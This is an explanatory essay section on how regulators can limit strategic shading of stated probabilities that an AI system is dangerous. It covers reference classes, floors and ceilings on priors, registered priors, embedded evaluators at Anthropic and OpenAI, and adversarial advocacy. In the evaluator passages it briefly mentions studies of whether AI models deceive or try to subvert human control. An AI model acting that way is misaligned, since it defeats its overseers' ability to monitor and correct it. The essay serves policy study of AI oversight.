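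### Taking the prior from a reference class

Promoters of roads and railways gain from a low cost forecast much as an AI developer gains from stating a low prior of danger. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) compared forecast and actual costs for 258 transport projects worth about $90 billion. Almost nine in ten cost more than forecast. The average overrun was 45% for rail, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads. Honest mistakes should fall on both sides of the actual cost and shrink with experience, but the overruns had not shrunk in 70 years. The paper concluded that strategic misrepresentation was the best explanation. Critics such as the engineer Peter Love reply that many projects grow after approval, so part of the overrun pays for additions the forecast didn't cover.

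Under the UK Treasury's guidance on optimism bias, officials correct forecasts without establishing who lied, by adding a percentage to the promoter's cost estimate. The percentage starts as high as 24% for a standard building and 66% for unusual civil engineering, and officials may lower it if the promoter shows that it has dealt with specific causes of overruns. In 2004, Flyvbjerg and the consultancy COWI wrote guidance for the Department for Transport that tied the percentage to the risk of overrun a funder would accept. For rail, it was 40% if the funder would accept an even chance of an overrun, and 57% for only a one-in-five chance.

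A correction like this needs a record of past forecasts and outcomes. The German banks have one, so a supervisor could correct new estimates that affect capital by multiplying them by about 1.4. But a bank that expects this can divide its estimate by 1.4 before reporting it. The supervisor would do better to ignore the bank's number and take the prior from past default rates alone, which statisticians call using a reference class.

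*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that human extinction from AI has no reference class. Scientists can extrapolate from thousands of small asteroid impacts to the rare large ones. For AI, people have tried comparisons such as animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, but these reveal little about whether anyone will lose control of a superintelligent system.

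A regulator judging one system could set the prior by counting earlier systems instead, but the parties would argue about which ones are comparable. Laplace's formula estimates the rate of danger by adding one to the number of dangerous systems and dividing by the total number of systems plus two. If none of 20 comparable systems was dangerous, the prior is 1/22, or 4.5%, and the evidence bar is 0.21. If none of 300 was, the prior is 0.33% and the bar is 3.0. The choice between these groups moves the bar by a factor of 14, which is far less than 1,100 but enough to switch the default from restricting the system to allowing it.

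An outside body, such as a national academy, could choose the class before anyone knows which systems it will apply to, so neither camp could be sure which choice would help it. The drawback is that every system in the class gets the same prior. An engineer with a good reason to think one system is ten times as dangerous as the others could not express this through the prior and would have to turn the reason into evidence.

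### Floors and ceilings

A gentler rule still uses a stated prior but limits how low or high it can be. With a floor of 0.1%, the evidence bar can't exceed 999/99, or about 10, whereas a developer could otherwise raise it to about 10,100 by reporting a prior of one in a million. A single flag from the imaginary test has a likelihood ratio of 18, so under the floor it is enough for a restriction whatever the developer reports. With a ceiling of 5%, a pass is enough to clear the system whatever an advocate reports, as under the worst-case rules.

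The regulator can choose these limits to suit the test it plans to run. If the floor and ceiling both lie between roughly 0.06% and 8.8%, where the imaginary test can change the decision, the result of a single test always determines the decision, and the stated prior matters only when test results conflict. One flag and one pass together have a likelihood ratio of 1.9, if the tests' errors are independent. They would raise a prior probability of danger of 0.1% to 0.19%, and one of 5% to 9%.

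On a panel, the floor and ceiling should be equally far from the danger threshold on the scale that the pooling rule uses. If the rule averages log-odds and the threshold is 1%, a floor of 0.1% requires a ceiling of about 9.25%. If A and B then report the floor and D and E report the ceiling, their reports cancel out, and the decision depends on whether C reports at least 1%, as it would under the median.

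The floor causes needless restrictions on systems that really are safer than it allows. Suppose a developer has good grounds for a prior of 0.01%. After a flag, the probability of danger is 0.18%, so the expected loss is about 0.18 units from allowing the system and about 1 unit from restricting it. The floor leads the regulator to restrict it anyway. Among 1,000 such systems, the test would flag about 50 by mistake, and the regulator would restrict all 50, though it would have allowed them using the honest prior.

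A floor also hides differences among the reports, because everyone who wants a system allowed will report exactly 0.1%, like the banks that bunch at a minimum capital charge. A floor makes most sense when the regulator has few other tools. Leitner and Yilmaz cite a 2008 model by Blum in which adding a minimum ratio of capital to assets to requirements based on reported risk can help a regulator with little power to audit or punish banks.

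### Registering the prior before the evidence arrives

Drug regulators let the company propose its own prior but ask for the details before the trial begins, according to FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2026), a summary of the draft guidance. Under the full draft, companies should also set their criteria for including earlier studies as evidence for the prior before they search for those studies, and show that they did not pick only the favourable ones. The draft adds that it sometimes helps to decide how to borrow from earlier trials before seeing their results.

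The draft also warns about priors so strong that new data can't change the conclusion. If a company tests a drug in children and builds its prior from the adult trials at full weight, the adult results alone may meet the usual standard for success, regardless of the results in children. The FDA therefore expects companies to discount older evidence in many cases, and some methods discount it more when the new results disagree with it. A developer's good record with last year's AI model could outweigh tests of this year's model in the same way.

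A second safeguard is to repeat the analysis with other plausible priors, which the draft also recommends, according to Becaris Publishing. The draft says it is often helpful to compare an informative prior with one that contains little or no outside information, to see how much the informative prior matters. The alternative need not be a sceptical prior, which in medicine means one that gives large benefits a low probability. The FDA says that sceptical priors "have not been standard practice" in drug development, though a company might consider one if several closely related drugs had failed.

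That comparison works less well for a yes-or-no question. In a drug trial, such a prior spreads belief thinly over many possible effects, and the data from a large trial usually outweigh it. For the question of whether an AI is dangerous, the obvious counterpart is a prior of 50%, which is ten times the highest honest belief on the panel of five. One pass on the imaginary test would lower it only to 9.5%, and a developer would need three passes to bring it below 1%.

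A sceptical prior is more useful here, provided it is sceptical of safety. For example, a developer might register a 0.1% prior probability of danger, and the regulator might repeat the analysis with 5%.

| Test result | Developer's registered 0.1% | Developer's registered 0.01% | Regulator's 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 0.01% (allow) | 0.001% (allow) | 0.55% (allow) |
| Flag | 1.8% (restrict) | 0.18% (allow) | 49% (restrict) |

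If the developer registers 0.1%, both priors lead to the same decision after either result, and nobody has to settle which is right. If it registers 0.01%, the two priors lead to different decisions after a flag. The regulator could order a second test, but a pass would leave the two probabilities at about 0.02% and 9%, so the rule still has to specify which prior prevails, and that prior will decide every disputed case.

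A registered prior also reflects only what a party knew on the day it filed. If a developer's engineers find something alarming a month later, its number is out of date. A regulator could accept only revisions that go against a party's interest, so developers could raise a registered prior and advocates could lower one. A developer that learns something reassuring would still have to present it as evidence.

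### Evaluators inside the companies

The people who know most about a system usually work for the company that wants to release it. In October 2026, Anthropic began giving outsiders employee-like access. According to *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, now has this access and will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess, which would remove the most obvious reason to report a low probability of danger.

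The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment, and Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic can't veto their reports (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026).

In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. METR could disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing material.

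Two weeks earlier, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under older terms. Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review but redacted nothing. However, the reviewers had seen only the company's own risk report, so they had fewer secrets to reveal. Deeper access seems to give the evaluator better grounds for a prior while leaving everyone else less able to check it.

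OpenAI announced narrower arrangements in November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four partners: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms differ between partners.

| | Apollo Research | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Length | four months, with a team of six | six weeks from early December |
| Subject | whether models try to subvert human control, and whether anyone would notice | how well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception and similar behaviour |
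| Redaction | OpenAI may request it for confidential material, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may request it for non-public information |
| Other limits on publishing | nothing learned from employees unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently | nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| What the evaluator may disclose about the limits | how redactions or a refused attestation affected its conclusions | which access OpenAI refused, and how refusals and redactions affected its conclusions |

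Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to explain its own limits as essential to the deal. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce takes no payment and that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends, but a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full, unredacted findings. A regulator could also ask for those findings.

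Apollo's rule on conversations, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), matters most for shading. Suppose OpenAI filed a probability of 0.5%, but its engineers privately told Apollo they believed 5%. That gap would be the best available sign of a shaded report, but Apollo could publish it only if OpenAI attested to it or Apollo could establish it some other way. If OpenAI declined to attest to it, Apollo could report the refusal, but readers would have to guess why OpenAI refused.

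NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Mowshowitz agrees but welcomes OpenAI's choice of partners and its decision to act voluntarily. He is less sure about Goodfire, whose findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and compares its role to contract work.

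Evaluators who own no shares may still have a conflict of interest. Before the METR team arrived, Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answered his title question with a flat no. He quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and argues that rules for financial auditors would disqualify many people with such ties. He also objects that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority METR has. Anthropic's chief executive had compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. An evaluator who hopes to be invited back has a reason to moderate an alarming estimate, and a legal right of access would weaken that reason.

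Close inspection may also leave less to find, as when the bank built only its crude model. In Leitner and Yilmaz's general version, full inspection is best when the bank gains either a great deal or almost nothing from knowing its own risks. When the gain is moderate, the regulator learns more by inspecting less often. AI developers need many safety tests themselves and would probably keep running them under inspection, but they could more easily do without a written estimate of the chance of catastrophe.

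### Letting opposed parties argue from evidence

Courts usually ask the two sides for evidence rather than a probability of guilt, and each side looks for evidence that helps its case. Economists have worked out when this lets a decision-maker reach the right answer, and the conditions depend on whether anyone can check the parties' claims.

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) assumes that the parties can withhold facts but can't invent them. With a single party, the decision-maker has to be sophisticated. If a regulator knows that a developer ran three tests and sees only two passes, it should assume that the third was a flag. A developer that expects this will disclose everything except the worst possible result, which the regulator infers anyway. But the regulator has to know that the third test took place and know the developer's interests.

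When the parties have opposed interests, even a naive decision-maker, one that takes evidence at face value, can decide correctly, provided that whenever it is about to make a mistake, someone who knows the relevant facts gains by revealing them. This condition often fails for AI because only the developer has the internal test results. Suppose the regulator's prior probability of danger is 1%, and a system has passed one test and failed another. Together the results imply a probability of 1.9%, so the regulator should restrict the system. If the developer reveals only the pass and no advocate knows about the failure, a naive regulator estimates 0.1% and allows the system.

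Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, ask who will look for evidence when the decision-maker can reward people only according to the decision. Suppose the default is a limited release. Evidence of danger alone leads to a restriction, evidence of safety alone leads to a full release, and finding both or neither leaves the default in place. Each search succeeds 40% of the time. A single investigator who earns a bonus whenever the decision departs from the default has a 40% chance of earning it after one search and a 48% chance after both. The second search adds only eight percentage points because the findings cancel out when both searches succeed. If each search succeeded 60% of the time, the second would lower the chance of a bonus from 60% to 48%.

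Using two opposing advocates avoids this problem. If each earns a bonus only when the decision goes their way, searching raises each one's chance of earning it from zero to 24% in the first case. The partisanship that makes their probabilities suspect also gives them a reason to search. But it gives them a reason to hide anything that helps the other side too, so the scheme works best when both have access to the same records.

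Krishna and Morgan (2001), in *A Model of Expertise*, study the harder case in which nobody can verify what the experts tell the decision-maker. Two experts who both know the truth speak in turn. If both are biased in the same direction, consulting the second never helps, so a regulator that has heard one developer learns nothing useful from another with a larger stake. If their biases are opposed, consulting both always helps, but a single round doesn't reveal the whole truth. Adding a round of rebuttal can reveal it, as long as the experts' biases are not too extreme.

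This last result offers little support for a debate over bare priors. A and E hold different beliefs about the probability of danger, rather than both knowing the true probability and disagreeing only about what to do, and no rebuttal can show that either stated belief is a lie. The models support debates over matters that both sides can examine, such as whether a test was sound or an incident happened as described. Even a perfect debate of that kind yields only a likelihood ratio, so the regulator still needs a prior, perhaps one from a reference class.

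### Deciding without stated probabilities

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would keep estimates of extinction risk out of public policy entirely. Their essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, considers three ways to justify such an estimate to a sceptic. The first is past frequency, which requires a reference class. The second is deduction from a reliable model of the process, which works for asteroids but not for AI. The third is personal judgement, which requires the sceptic to trust the forecaster, but nobody has a track record with events like this.

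They also argue that a government that limits people's freedom owes them reasons they could accept, and that a guess expressed as a percentage is not such a reason. They suspect the guesses run too high, because people who find AI frightening or world-changing are more likely to join the field, and because a high number can signal commitment within the AI safety community. They set aside the reasons why forecasters might guess too low, on the grounds that only high estimates are currently being used to justify restrictions. They would rather governments adopt policies that help even if the risk is negligible.

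In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) warn against waiting for better evidence. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and that record helped engineers discount warnings. Companies also influence which evidence exists, and the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used calls for more research to delay regulation. In the running example, demanding very strong evidence has the same effect as stating a very low prior, and an interested party can make the demand without committing to a number. Casper and colleagues want regulators to begin with rules that reveal evidence.

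A more basic reply is that a regulator who refuses to state a probability still implies one by deciding. If restricting a safe system costs 1 and allowing a dangerous one costs 99, allowing a system implies that the probability of danger is below 1%, and restricting it implies that the probability is at least 1%. One reader of the essay similarly argued that if the risk is too uncertain to justify restrictions, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restrictions would probably increase it.

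The reply proves less than it seems to, because a decision reveals only a combination of how probable someone thinks danger is and how bad they think each kind of error would be. Someone who thinks a miss is only nine times as bad as a false alarm could allow the same system at any probability below 10%. A rule can also be compatible with many priors at once. Suppose the regulator restricts every system that the imaginary test flags and allows every system that passes. That rule is right for every prior at which the test can change the decision, which includes all the honest beliefs on the panel of five. The members disagree widely about the danger, but all five should accept the rule if they agree with the regulator about how bad each error would be, so the regulator doesn't need to ask for their priors.

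Such a rule requires a test with known error rates, and no such test exists yet for the worst dangers. It also treats every system alike until the test result is known.

| Option | Shading it stops | Information it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Prior from a reference class | any stated prior, though both camps can argue about the class | what people know about this particular system |
| Floor and ceiling | reports beyond the limits | honest beliefs beyond the limits |
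| Registered prior with a second analysis | choosing a prior to fit the result | reassuring or alarming news after filing, unless the rule permits revisions |
| Embedded evaluators | low estimates from people who gain by release | evidence that the company redacts, and estimates that staff stop writing down |
| Opposed parties arguing from evidence | bare numbers from either camp | hunches that nobody can document, and facts known only to the side they hurt |
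| Fixed rule based on a test, with no stated prior | all stated priors | any reason to expect an unusually safe or dangerous system |
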